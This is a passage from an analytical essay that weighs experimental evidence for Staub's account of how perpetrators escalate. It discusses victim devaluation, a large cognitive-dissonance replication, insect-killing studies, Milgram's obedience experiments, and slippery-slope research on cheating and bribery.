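Seventy-two female students watched another student apparently receive painful shocks for her mistakes in a learning task. She was an actor and received no shocks. Some observers expected to see her suffer again in a second session. Others could vote to move her to a session where she would earn money for correct answers instead, and they learned that the vote had succeeded. Observers described her less favourably when they expected her suffering to continue and could do nothing about it than when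 they knew they had rescued her.

The harshest ratings of the victim came from observers who had heard her say she was afraid of the shocks but would go through with them so that the observers could get their course credit. Lerner and Simmons reasoned that a good person suffering for others especially threatens the belief that the world is just. But these observers were also benefiting from her pain, so they may have been harsh partly to justify themselves.

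Several researchers repeated and varied this experiment over the next decade, with mixed results. David Aderman, Sharon Brehm and Lawrence Katz found in 1974 that the instructions made a large difference. Observers given instructions like the original ones again looked down on the victim, while those told to imagine themselves in her place instead tended to see her favourably. Just-world thinking therefore seems to depend on how people watch. The original experiment also spread 72 students over six conditions, so it provides little evidence of how strong the tendency is.

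This experiment matters to Staub's theory mainly for what it shows about bystanders. People who had done nothing to the victim still came to think less of her, so self-justification cannot be the only cause of devaluation. A perpetrator also watches his victim suffer, so his contempt need not come from his own acts.

### The largest test of cognitive dissonance

In the 1960s, researchers increasingly held that dissonance changes people's attitudes only when they act freely. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a textbook chapter by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, explains that this requirement also helped to distinguish dissonance theory from its rivals. For example, *Attitude Change and Attitude Attribution* reported an experiment in which 108 women told someone that a dull task was interesting. Lower pay made the women like the task more only if they had been free to refuse and the lie had unpleasant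 consequences. When they had to tell the lie, higher pay made them like the task more.

Researchers usually tested the role of choice by asking students to write an essay against their own views. They reminded some students that they could refuse and told others to write it. The researchers expected the students who felt free to move further toward the position they had defended. In 1983, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper had students who opposed a campus alcohol ban write in favour of it, with ten students in each condition. They found a very large difference, 2.4 standard deviations, between those who had a choice and the comparison groups.

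Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran an improved version of this experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. "Induced compliance" means getting people to act against their own attitudes. The researchers recruited 4,898 students and fixed their design and main analyses before collecting data. They excluded students who had guessed the study's purpose, those who did not expect to be at the university the following year, and some others, which left 3,822 for the main comparison.

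In most laboratories, students gave their opinions of university policies, including a rise in tuition fees, at least a week before the experiment. They later learned that a committee was considering such a rise and wanted arguments for it. They had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs, which they were told would go directly to the committee. The experimenter reminded one group that taking part was voluntary, asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form. He simply told a second group to begin. A third group also had a choice, but wrote about other issues that future committees should look into.

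| | Wrote for the policy, free to refuse | Wrote for the policy, told to write | Wrote about other issues, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Rise in support for the policy (points on a 1–9 scale) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

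Students who had a choice felt much freer, but they changed their attitudes no more than students who were told to write. The difference in attitude change was 0.017 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.11. Earlier meta-analyses had estimated it at 0.51 or 0.81. The results did not differ reliably between laboratories, so careless work at a few of them can't easily explain the finding.

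Vaidis and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the students who refused to write or ignored the instructions, as earlier researchers usually did. This removed 11% of the students who had a choice and 6% of those who didn't. The difference between the groups rose slightly, to 0.048 standard deviations, but was still not statistically significant. The early experiments had only ten or fifteen people in a group, so excluding two of them could have changed the results a great deal.

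Support for higher fees rose by about half a point more among students who argued for them than among those who wrote about something else, a modest difference of 0.31 standard deviations. The students who argued for higher fees still strongly opposed them afterwards, with average support of about 2.6 out of 9.

### What is left of the theory?

Here, people who acted under orders changed their minds just as much as those who had a choice. This is a serious problem for the standard account of self-justification, according to which people under orders can blame someone else and so have no need to change their minds.

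The result is less damaging to Festinger's original theory, which was about inconsistency and gave choice a less central role. Students who wrote against their own views felt more uncomfortable and conflicted, as he would have expected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Willem Sleegers, who helped lead the project, said the effect of the essay tended to support the theory's core hypothesis.

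But the discomfort does not seem to explain the change. Among students who had a choice, those who reported more discomfort and conflict were less favourable to the policy afterwards. We might expect the opposite if students had changed their attitudes to relieve their discomfort. This evidence isn't decisive, because students described their feelings only after giving their opinion, and those who had changed their minds may no longer have remembered feeling bad. The students who most disliked the idea of higher fees may also have found the essay most unpleasant to write.

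Another explanation is that the students persuaded themselves. Anyone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may find some of them quite good. Self-perception could also produce the change, though it does not explain why the students felt uncomfortable.

Which explanation is right matters for Staub's theory. If people change because they think of arguments, the experiment supports what he wrote about propagandists coming to believe their own propaganda. But it would be much weaker evidence about a guard who hits a prisoner and doesn't have to argue for anything.

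### The defence of free choice

Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that the students without a choice still felt fairly free. These students' average rating was 4.44, close to the middle of the scale, so they may have felt responsible for the essay too. The two psychologists repeated the point in a Psychology Today column, available as QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026). They also asked why anyone would choose to replicate a 1983 article when only one of its two experiments had found the predicted attitude change.

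Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the data by how free the students said they felt instead of by group. Those who wrote in favour of the policy moved toward it only if they reported feeling very free. Pauer and colleagues concluded that people's sense of choice is crucial after all.

The replicators, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), answered both objections in *When Replication Fails*. They found nine earlier experiments in which the group without a choice had felt even freer than the same group in the replication, yet the researchers had interpreted the results as supporting the theory. They also pointed out that the reanalysis showed only a correlation. Students with strong views about fees may have felt less free when writing against those views and also been harder to persuade. Among students who wrote about other issues,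 those who felt freer moved less toward the policy, and it isn't clear how dissonance theory would explain that.

The two objections are also hard to reconcile. If attitude change increases gradually with the feeling of freedom, as the reanalysis suggests, a two-point gap in that feeling should have produced at least a small difference between the groups. If freedom matters only above some threshold, most of the students given no choice must already have been above it. This is possible, but nobody had specified such a threshold in advance. Sleegers and colleagues did accept that consent forms now emphasise freedom more than they used to, which might make it harder to create a group that feels it has no choice.

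Eddie Harmon-Jones and four colleagues argued more broadly in *Valid replications require valid methods (2025)* that replications of experiments on motivation and emotion often fail because of "messy methods". The laboratory's appearance, the cover story and the experimenter's behavior can all affect what participants feel, and these are harder to control when many experimenters run one study. The criticism is sensible, since we would learn little from a null result in a badly run experiment.

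Replication Index's *Valid Replications Require Valid Methods—And Originals Don’t?* objected that if small differences in procedure can eliminate an effect, the original researchers should often have failed to find it too. Yet more than 90% of the results in psychology journals have been positive. The most likely explanation is that many failures were never published.

Sleegers and colleagues had already assessed the quality of 104 earlier experiments that used essays to test the effect of choice. Half of the experiments had 13.5 or fewer people per condition, and none had the roughly 86 needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology. None of the researchers had preregistered their experiments by publicly committing to a plan before seeing the data.

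Critics had also suggested that an unrelated task at the start of the session might have weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues replied that people outside the laboratory are almost always in the middle of doing something, so an effect this fragile would hardly ever appear in everyday life. This is an even bigger problem for dissonance-based explanations of genocide, because a theory of atrocity needs a process that works on tired, frightened and distracted people.

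The replicators tested only one way of producing cognitive dissonance and did not claim to have disproved the theory. Buttlar and colleagues recommend studying it in other ways, including through the "meat paradox", the conflict many people feel between caring about animals and eating them. A registered replication published in 2024 supported earlier research finding that people credit animals with less of a mind when they think of them as food. Seeing animals this way is closer to devaluing a victim than writing about tuition fees is, but it may not be a good guide to how people would come to see their neighbours.

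### Does contempt come before harm or after it?

In the experiments by Davis and Jones and by Glass, people thought less of the victim after harming them. Contempt can also come before harm. In 1975, Albert Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson had students set the strength of electric shocks for a group of strangers. Students who had overheard an assistant describe the strangers as animalistic, in a single remark unrelated to anything the students had done, gave stronger shocks than those who had heard him praise them.

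So contempt and cruelty could reinforce each other, as Staub thought. But each of these experiments tested only one half of the cycle. To find out whether it keeps going, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and see whether those who come to despise someone hurt him and then despise him more.

In Staub's historical cases, contempt for the victims usually existed long before the perpetrators were born. Germans in the 1930s had grown up with antisemitism, so a young man who joined a boycott of Jewish shops would already have learned to look down on Jews. Taking part may have deepened his contempt, which would fit the result that giving shocks lowered white students' opinions of their partner most when the partner was black. Staub's theory allows for this, since he considered prior devaluation the most important cultural condition for genocide.

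Staub's claim that people change more when nobody forces them now looks like the weakest part of his account. If the large replication is right, and its result also holds for harm, then acting under orders does not protect people from coming to think worse of those they harm. That would help explain why the American veteran who fired on civilians only after an officer threatened him still came to enjoy it. It would also remove a tension in Staub's theory. He thought leaders made killing easier by taking responsibility for it, as Himmler did, but on the standard account of dissonance, men who could blame Himmler would have had less reason to despise their victims.

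The devaluation step therefore deserves only moderate confidence. Hurting people plausibly makes us think less of them, and several experiments found this, but they were small, and the best modern study of the supposed mechanism did not find the effect of choice that they depended on. That study also involved no victim, so it doesn't show how much people's opinions would change after they had hurt someone badly. The changes researchers have measured were shifts on a rating scale a few minutes after the act. Staub's theory also requires that the lower opinion last and make people more willing to hurt the victim again.

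## Does doing harm make further harm more likely?

In the 2000s, the psychologist Andy Martens and his colleagues used insects to test whether doing harm makes people more willing to do it again.

### The extermination machine

Their machine was an electric coffee grinder with a tube fixed on top. Participants dropped live insects down the tube and pressed a button, and they could hear and feel the blades spin. According to Improbable Research's *Dr. Martens’ Extermination Machine* (2012), no insect was hurt because a hidden stopper kept them away from the blades, and the researchers put torn paper in the grinder to imitate the sound of crushed insects.

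In their first experiments, published in 2007, Martens and his colleagues varied how many insects people had to kill as "practice", then gave everyone a fixed time to kill at their own pace. People who had to kill more at the start went on to kill more when they could choose the number. But according to Blatter's summary in *Does it Bug You?* (2017), this happened only among people who saw some similarity between themselves and small insects.

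Martens and his colleagues explained this as self-justification. People who feel a little kinship with woodlice may be uneasy after killing several of them, and one way to feel better is to treat the killing as ordinary and carry on. People who feel no kinship have nothing to justify. Killing more in the second phase did seem to improve people's mood. But the effect appeared in only some of the participants, so it needs more caution than one that appeared in all of them. It also fits poorly with Staub's account, in which perpetrators find it easier to kill as their victims come to seem less like themselves. Perhaps people who feel kinship with a victim need an excuse for the harm they have done, and then find one by devaluing the victim.

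The experimenter ordered the first killings and left the later ones up to the participant. The American veteran who fired on civilians went through the same sequence.

One simpler explanation was that practice had made people faster, since putting insects into a tube takes a little skill. In 2010, Martens, Spee Kosloff and Lydia Eckstein Jackson tested this by having participants start with either one insect or five, and telling some of them that the machine did not really kill. According to the abstract, reprinted by Lewis (2010) in *Crossing the Line*, starting with five insects raised the later number only among people who believed they were killing. Among those who started with five, the believers also went on to put in more insects than the people who knew the killing was fake. The researchers took this as a sign that people were motivated to kill more. If killing five insects had only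 made the believers less squeamish, they should have caught up with the people who had nothing to be squeamish about, but not overtaken them.

An experimenter who asks for five deaths instead of one may also imply that killing insects is fine. To deal with this, Martens and Kosloff (2012), in *Evidence that Killing Escalates Within‐Subjects in a Bug‐Killing Paradigm*, gave everyone the same instructions and compared each person's first round with their second. Jarrett (2012), in *How killing begets more killing (of bugs)*, describes the procedure. Fifty undergraduates each sat alone with 21 woodlice, which the researchers had warmed with a hair dryer so that they were visibly alive. The students had 12 seconds to put as many as they wanted into the machine. The researcher then came back briefly and told them to do it for another 12 seconds. Half the students knew that the funnel was blocked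 and no woodlouse would die.

Students who thought the killing was real put in an average of 4.6 woodlice in the first round and 5.4 in the second. Those who knew it was fake put in about 5.5 both times. Both groups had the same amount of practice, so practice can't explain the increase.

Martens and Kosloff concluded that killing escalates, but these numbers fit a more modest conclusion, that the believers were reluctant at first and the reluctance wore off, without any added desire to kill. They started about one woodlouse behind the others and ended level with them. However, 5.5 woodlice in 12 seconds is roughly one every two seconds. If that is close to the fastest anyone can go, the experiment could not have detected a stronger desire to kill.

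Staub described a similar loss of reluctance in Eichmann, but people can lose their reluctance without changing their values. The students may have discovered that the task was less unpleasant than they feared, or noticed that the researcher came back and didn't seem to mind.

The increase was also small, at less than one woodlouse per person, with about 25 people in each group. The experiment measured the same kind of harm a few seconds later, whereas Staub's theory is about people moving on to worse kinds of harm over months or years.

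No laboratory unconnected with Martens appears to have repeated the escalation experiments, although several have used similar machines to study other questions. Webber (2014), in *The Role of Target "Humanness" on Killing*, found that people were less willing to volunteer to kill insects that had names instead of numbers. Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026), in *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, had 205 American students use a machine that supposedly crushed ladybirds. Students who operated it from another room felt less bad than those who sat beside it, but they did not reliably kill more. In both groups, those who felt worse had killed fewer. Bad feelings may have held people back, or killing more may have dulled the feelings. The study cannot tell which, because the researchers asked about feelings only afterwards.

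Ismail ran another experiment at Martens's own university, Canterbury in New Zealand, reported in *Effects of genetic and experiential explanations for killing on subsequent bug-killing behaviour*. He had half of his participants kill one insect first. He also gave some participants a text that explained insect-killing by genes, and others one that explained it by experience. Those who read the genetic explanation thought killing insects was more acceptable, particularly if they had already killed one. This fits the idea that people who have done harm are more receptive to excuses for it. However, the genetic explanation did not change how many insects they went on to kill.

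### Milgram's thirty switches

People often cite Milgram's obedience experiments, which he ran at Yale in the early 1960s, as evidence that small steps lead to terrible acts. Each participant played a "teacher" who had to punish a "learner" with electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The control panel had thirty switches, from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15, and the teacher had to move up one switch after each mistake. If he hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. The learner was an actor who received no shocks and whose protests came at set voltages.

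In the best-known version, 26 of the 40 teachers went all the way to 450 volts. Macmillan's *Milgram’s follow-up obedience experiment* notes that they did so even though the learner had mentioned a heart condition, cried out in protest from 150 volts, and protested in agony after 330.

In Milgram's experiment, each shock was only slightly stronger than the one before. A man who has just given 300 volts will find it hard to say what is wrong with 315, because any reason he gives would also apply to what he has already done. Stopping would mean admitting that he has been hurting someone for no good reason, and he can put off that admission by continuing. Milgram made this argument, and the psychologist Steven Gilbert drew attention to it again in 1981. If the argument is right, Milgram's participants could move through much of Staub's continuum in less than an hour.

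Milgram never asked a group of participants to give 450 volts at the outset, as Freedman and Fraser had done with their large requests, so we can't tell how much the steps increased obedience. They would account for most of it if one in ten people would have pressed the last switch immediately, but almost none of it if six in ten would have.

Milgram asked psychiatrists to predict how many people would continue to 450 volts when the shocks increased by steps. They said about one in a thousand, which was far too low. Their prediction is therefore weak evidence that hardly anyone would have given 450 volts straight away, since there is no reason to trust them more about a single large shock.

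Milgram's variations of the experiment offer a little evidence on this question. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 of them, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% went to the maximum of 450 volts. The rate varied widely, even among versions with the same switches in the same order. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, for example, only about a fifth of participants obeyed to the end, and some secretly gave weaker shocks than he had ordered. So the steps were not enough to get most people to 450 volts without the experimenter in the room, though they may still have been necessary.

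### What people did when they could choose

In one version, Milgram let 40 participants choose the level of each shock. Only one went to 450 volts, and 38 never went above 150. Researchers who combined the 21 versions reported in The Conversation's *Revisiting Milgram's shocking obedience experiments* that the most powerful factor was whether the experimenter told the teacher to give steadily rising shocks.

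That instruction combined a series of small steps with an order to move up through them. Participants who chose their own level had neither, so the comparison doesn't show whether the others went further because the steps were small or because someone was telling them to go on. The restraint of those who chose their own level does show that most people did not want to hurt the learner badly.

This result counts against the idea that mild harm quickly leads to severe harm by itself. The participants shocked the learner repeatedly, at levels they chose themselves. Staub thought that people change most when nobody forces them, so by his account these participants should have been especially likely to increase the shocks. Perhaps an hour was too short for that, or the shocks they chose were so weak that they had little to justify.

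Staub cited other experiments in which the teachers chose the level of punishment themselves and tended to raise it as the session went on, although nobody had told them to. These experiments are closer to his theory than Milgram's main experiment, in which an authority pushed the teachers to continue. But as Staub pointed out, one of them had no neutral condition, so it can't show that doing harm caused the increase. People may raise any setting as they get used to it, or lose patience with a learner who keeps making mistakes. Martens and Kosloff dealt with a similar problem by including students who knew that the woodlice were safe.

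Milgram's participants may have kept the shocks low because of the learner's complaints. These began at fairly mild shocks, so anyone who went higher soon heard how the shocks were affecting him.

### Why people stopped at 150 volts

Packer (2008), in *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, looked at eight of the experiments and found that in all eight, people were most likely to refuse at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be released. Versions in which more people refused at that point had lower obedience overall, which was not true of any other voltage. The learner's increasing expressions of pain made no apparent difference. If participants kept raising the voltage because no step was much worse than the last, we might instead expect refusals to be spread across many voltages, or to become more common as the learner's screams got worse.

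Packer suggested that people who refused believed the learner's right to end the experiment overrode the experimenter's orders. When the learner demanded to be released, the next shock was only 15 volts stronger than the last, but it would go to a man who no longer agreed to take part. So small steps do not necessarily keep people from noticing a moral line. Some people noticed it when the learner pointed it out, and his demand stopped more of them than his screams did.

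Most people went on, however, and in the best-known version 79% of those who continued past 150 volts went to the end. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, relied on this figure to run a version that an ethics board would accept. He stopped the experiment once participants had heard the learner's protest at 150 volts and shown whether they would continue. In the main condition, 70% were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's experiment, and Burger inferred that most of those who were ready to continue would have gone to the end.

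Alan Elms, who had worked on the original experiments, objected in *Obedience Lite* that Burger had removed much of the stress that made them interesting. Burger's version is also of limited use for studying escalation, because it stops before the worst of it. It shows that people today will still agree to override a plea for release, but it can't show whether overriding one changes what they do next.

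The 79% has two possible explanations. Staub would say that someone who has ignored a man's plea to be let out now has more to justify, and so finds each further shock easier. But the people most likely to refuse had also just left the experiment. Those who remained may have been willing to go to 450 volts from the beginning, without being changed by passing 150. Researchers could test this by starting a comparable group above 150 volts, with a learner already demanding to be released, and seeing how many went on.

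Small steps may also affect people who only watch. Hartson and Sherman (2012) had people read about wrongs that built up gradually. In their first study, women judged a man less guilty of rape when his behaviour had escalated gradually and they had already committed to the view that its ambiguous beginning was appropriate. Staub similarly claims that bystanders who accept an early measure find it harder to condemn a later one. The study tested judgments of a written story, though, and doesn't show that the man himself would have felt less guilty.

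### Obedience or belief in the cause

Milgram's main explanation for obedience was that people enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher have proposed "engaged followership" instead. They argue that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in his research. With Joanne Smith, they had psychologists and students rate how strongly participants in 15 versions of Milgram's experiment would identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Obedience was higher in the versions where the raters expected participants to identify more with the experimenter.

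On this view, the steps matter much less. A person who believes the research is important might give a strong shock without giving weaker ones first, and someone who sides with the learner will stop however slowly the voltage rises. This view would also explain why 150 volts is the turning point. Until then the participant can think of the learner as a partner in the research, but once the learner asks to leave, the participant has to take sides. Staub would probably agree with much of this, since he thought most perpetrators shared their leaders' aims. But he also thought that acting on those aims made perpetrators share them more fully, and ratings of the different versions of Milgram's experiment can't show whether participants' loyalties changed during the session.

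The evidence for engaged followership is mixed. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* (Götz, Mitschke and Eder, 2023) cites one experiment in which people were mostly more obedient when the task looked like typical science, and a re-analysis of Milgram's records in which few obedient participants explained themselves by identifying with science. Another re-analysis found that participants who suspected the shocks were fake gave stronger ones, on average, than those who believed in them. This is a problem for other explanations too, because some of the people who went furthest up the scale may have thought they were hurting nobody.

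Götz and colleagues then used a version of the insect grinder to study obedience directly. An experimenter told German volunteers to destroy coffee beans, then a paper crane, then seven live beetles, one after another. In one group, he gave the instructions and pressed anyone who objected to continue. In the other, he also reminded those who objected that the decision was theirs. The beetles were safe, as in the earlier experiments. In a second experiment, the researchers left out the crane and asked how responsible people felt.

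| | Told to destroy the beetles | Reminded that they could decide |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 22 of 23 destroyed all seven | 7 of 22 |
| Second experiment | 22 of 31 | 11 of 30 |

Most people who were reminded of their freedom refused, so we can't dismiss the task by saying that nobody minds killing insects. The order made a large difference, much as it did in Milgram's experiments.

In the second experiment, only two people who started on the live beetles stopped before the last one, and 33 killed all seven. Almost everyone who was going to refuse did so before the first beetle. Because most people had made up their minds at the beginning, killing one beetle can explain little of their willingness to kill the next. Each beetle was also much like the one before. Milgram's participants stopped partway more often, mainly when the learner gave them a new reason to stop.

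The obedient participants did not behave as if they were in an agentic state. They felt worse after destroying live beetles than after grinding coffee beans, and they rated their own responsibility close to the top of the scale, even though the experimenter had told those who objected that he was responsible. Engaged followership does not fit perfectly either, because appealing to the purpose of the research persuaded few people. In the video recordings from the first experiment, most of those who obeyed seemed to feel obliged rather than enthusiastic. Götz and colleagues suggested that participants saw themselves as part of a joint task and found it hard to let the experimenter down.

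Such an obligation could keep someone going through a series of harmful acts without changing his values, and it might end when he left the room. But people who still feel responsible for what they did under orders have something to justify afterwards, which fits Staub's theory better than an agentic state does. Himmler's promise may therefore have made it easier for his men to start killing without making them feel much less responsible for it.

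## Do small steps lead further into wrongdoing than one large step?

Milgram's experiments lacked a comparison group that started at 450 volts. A direct test of small steps would give two similar groups the chance to do the same act, but only one group would do milder versions of it first. If more people in that group then did the final act, the steps would have led some of them to do something they would otherwise have refused to do.

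No ethics board would allow researchers to compare small steps with one large step using serious harm, so the direct evidence comes mostly from experiments on cheating and bribery for small sums. These experiments can show whether small steps make people more willing to break a rule. They can't show whether small steps lead people to devalue their victims, because a student who overstates her test score has no victim in front of her.

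### Approving other people's lies

In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) tested whether people accept others' dishonesty more readily when it grows slowly. They showed 76 people pictures of jars of pennies, each with an estimate of how much money the jar held. Participants could reject the estimate or sign a statement that they believed it was within 10% of the truth. Signing earned them 4% of the estimate, so inflated estimates paid more. But a computer checked one in ten at random, and participants lost $5 if they had approved one that was too far off. The setup was meant to resemble the position of auditors, who have a financial reason to please the companies they check.

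The jars always held about $10. Half of the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, and then the estimates jumped to about $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14 in the eleventh. Both groups saw the same estimates in the last six rounds. People who had seen the slow rise approved 52% of them, compared with 24% for those who had seen the jump. In a second experiment with 74 people, the approval rates for the first two rounds at $14 were 43% after the slow rise and 12% after the jump.

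People also got used to the sudden jump. Only 3% of them approved the first $14 estimate, but 37% approved the sixth. They may have become more tolerant of lying, or they may have begun to doubt their own judgment. The second experiment suggests that doubt played some part after the slow rise. Participants had to estimate the last four jars themselves, and earned money only if they came within 10% of the truth. Their average guess was $11.14 after the slow rise and $10.23 after the jump. Someone who approves an estimate because they misjudged the jar isn't knowingly approving a lie. But an estimate of $14 is within 10% of the truth only if the jar holds at least $12.73, which is more than either average guess, so most people who approved it probably didn't believe it.

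These results now deserve very little weight. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative experiment from the paper, that it did not confirm the original result, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He was writing on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report on the data behind their joint papers. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments and that he never had the raw data. Without this paper, the idea that onlookers accept wrongdoing more easily when it grows slowly depends on weaker evidence, such as Hartson and Sherman's study of written stories.

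### Cheating for rising rewards

Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015), in *The Slippery Slope*, studied cheating by the participants themselves. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one of their four experiments, in which 73 students solved three rounds of maths problems, marked their own answers and paid themselves from an envelope. The researchers later used hidden codes on the sheets to see who had cheated. One group earned 25 cents per correct answer in the first round, $1 in the second and $2.50 in the third. Another group earned nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 per correct answer in the third. The rest earned $2.50 per correct answer in every round.

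Students whose rewards rose gradually cheated at twice the rate of the others. Those offered $2.50 throughout had just as many chances to cheat, for more money, and just as long to notice that nobody seemed to be checking. So neither practice alone nor the discovery that cheating was safe easily explains the difference. However, each group had only about 24 students.

In another of these experiments, 92 people judged 50 times which side of a screen had more dots, and could earn more by giving the wrong answer. The chances to profit from lying increased gradually for some people and came suddenly in the last five rounds for others. Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, reanalysed the data and counted the people who ended the task by giving the better-paid answer every time. They found 12 (26.1%) in the gradual group and 3 (6.5%)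 in the sudden group. A further experiment by Welsh and colleagues, with 207 people, showed the same pattern.

Welsh and colleagues argued that people find small wrongs easy to excuse, and that making excuses then prepares them for larger wrongs. Just before the end of the dots task, they asked participants whether they agreed with excuses such as that nobody should be blamed for a wrong answer when the dots vanish so quickly. People in the gradual group agreed more, and people who agreed more were more likely to cheat. But according to Reeck and Ariely, everyone who ended up cheating constantly had started doing so before answering these questions. The excuses may therefore have resulted from the cheating.

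Mulder and van Dijk (2020), in *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior*, pointed out another problem, that people inclined to cheat may simply be inclined to make excuses too. In their first experiment, 373 people imagined splitting a €40 restaurant bill with three others on a business trip, then claiming either their own €10 or the whole €40 from their employer. To address the problem, they assigned some people to write why claiming the whole bill was acceptable, and others why it was wrong. Everyone then imagined a similar dinner on a later trip. Those who had written excuses were more inclined to overclaim, by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale.

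Writing excuses had about the same effect whether people had imagined making an honest or a dishonest first claim. So excuses seem to make wrongdoing easier, at least in the imagination, even for people who haven't already done something wrong. If this is also true of harm, propaganda could have some of the effect that Staub attributed to earlier steps.

### Why would one large bribe be easier?

*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) found that people were more likely to commit a serious wrong when the chance came suddenly than when it came gradually. In the first of its four experiments, 86 students played the head of a construction company bidding against a rival for a $120,000 contract over five rounds. If both made the same bid, they split the contract. Some students could bribe the awarding official with a private holiday, which gave them the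 advantage in all later rounds. Others could first invite him to a banquet, for a smaller advantage, and later add the holiday. The two routes cost the same overall.

Jacobs, in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*, reported that the odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher when students could offer the severe bribe, a holiday, straight away. The later experiments, including one with real money and one in which real people played every role, gave similar results, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a "Golden Opportunity" to Bribe Arises, It's Hard to Pass Up*. Participants rated the severe bribe as less moral than the mild one.

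Köbis and colleagues suggested that people who want to think well of themselves may find one large act easier to justify than two acts, because each act is a separate threat to their self-image. *Leaping into Corruption*, which Köbis co-wrote for Scientific American, also suggests that a sudden opportunity may make people feel they are finally getting what they deserve.

A simpler explanation is that the gradual route takes two decisions to bribe, and a player can stop at either. If 60% of players would take any given chance to bribe, and each decision were independent of the last, 60% would reach the severe bribe by the sudden route but only 36% by the gradual one, even if giving the banquet had no effect on anyone. The experiment still shows which route leads more people to severe bribery, but not whether giving the banquet made a player more willing to offer the holiday. To test that,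 researchers could assign some players to give the banquet and then offer everyone the chance to add the holiday.

In Bahník and Vranka's *No evidence of moral licensing in a laboratory bribe-taking task* (2022), 297 people sorted 200 objects by colour. Some objects came with a bribe for sorting them by shape instead, and every object sorted into the wrong colour cost a charity money. Among people who were offered bribes of every size throughout, those who had taken the last bribe were more likely to take the next. This counts against the idea that each bribe needs a fresh justification and that justifications run out, which would make people more reluctant after taking a bribe. Mulder and van Dijk's finding that excuses written for one expense claim carried over to another also counts against it. However, people who had just taken a large bribe seemed somewhat less likely to take the next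 one than people who had just taken a small one. That difference could be chance, or those who had taken a large bribe may have felt that they had earned enough.

Bahník and Vranka also compared the order of the bribes. One group had low bribes for the first 100 objects and high ones for the rest, another had the reverse, and the control group had a mixture. Starting with low bribes did not lead people to take more of the high ones. The control group took high bribes about 7 percentage points more often than low ones. In the group that started with low bribes, the gap was only about 2 points, although the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. People who started with low bribes may have got into the habit of refusing. People also took fewer bribes as the session went on, as they did in another experiment, reported in *Predictors of Bribe-Taking*.

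But small bribes in this experiment were not small steps in Staub's sense, because the charity lost the same amount whether the bribe was large or small. Taking a small bribe meant doing the same harm for less money, and most people refused. Those who refused had no wrongdoing of their own that could lead to more.

### Do lies grow with repetition?

In 2016, Neil Garrett and colleagues reported that lies tend to grow as people repeat them. Participants advised a partner on how much money was in a jar of pennies. In the parts of the experiment where they earned more by exaggerating, their exaggerations grew over time. The researchers scanned the brains of 25 people during the task and focused on the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. The review *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge* explains that the amygdala's response to self-serving lies weakened over the session,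 and that a drop in the response predicted a larger increase in dishonesty on the next trial.

The weaker amygdala response resembles Staub's account of how Eichmann's revulsion faded. But the amygdala responds to many things besides guilt, so we can't be sure what the weaker response means. Garrett and colleagues also had no group who could tell only large lies from the start. People may have started cautiously and exaggerated more once they saw nothing happened, in which case the small lies did not make them more dishonest.

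Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022), in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, did not find this growth in dishonesty in two experiments with dice. In the first, 40 people privately rolled a die 90 times and expected more money for reporting higher numbers. Honest reports would average 3.5. The participants' reports averaged 3.82 in the first half and 3.70 in the second, a fall that could be chance. In the second experiment, 46 people did not lie reliably more over time, even when only one randomly chosen roll counted towards their pay, as in Garrett's experiment. Neither experiment closely replicated Garrett's, because participants had to memorise strings of letters while they rolled and could not report a number above six, which limited how far their lies could grow. The results still suggest that repetition alone doesn't always make people more dishonest.

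Some people do end up lying at every opportunity. In Reeck and Ariely's experiments with the dots task, 19 out of 36 people did so in the first and 15 out of 78 in the second. Once they were lying constantly, they answered much faster, which suggests that they had stopped considering each answer. But at least one person in the second experiment lied constantly from the first trial, so not all of them built up to it gradually.

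The constant cheaters' values do not seem to have changed much. In a third experiment, with 79 people, they rated their own behaviour as less ethical than other participants rated theirs, and they condemned constant cheating in general about as much as the others did. They did expect to feel less ashamed of stealing paper from work, but they may have felt that way before the experiment.

The lying also depended heavily on the reward. Reeck and Ariely reanalysed Garrett's data and found that 52% of people ended up lying constantly when it paid them and hurt their partner, but only 8% of the same people did so when lying would have cost them money and helped their partner. If their values had changed as Staub described, we would expect some sign of it after the reward was gone. These people seem to have fallen into a profitable habit that they still considered wrong.

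### Shifting standards

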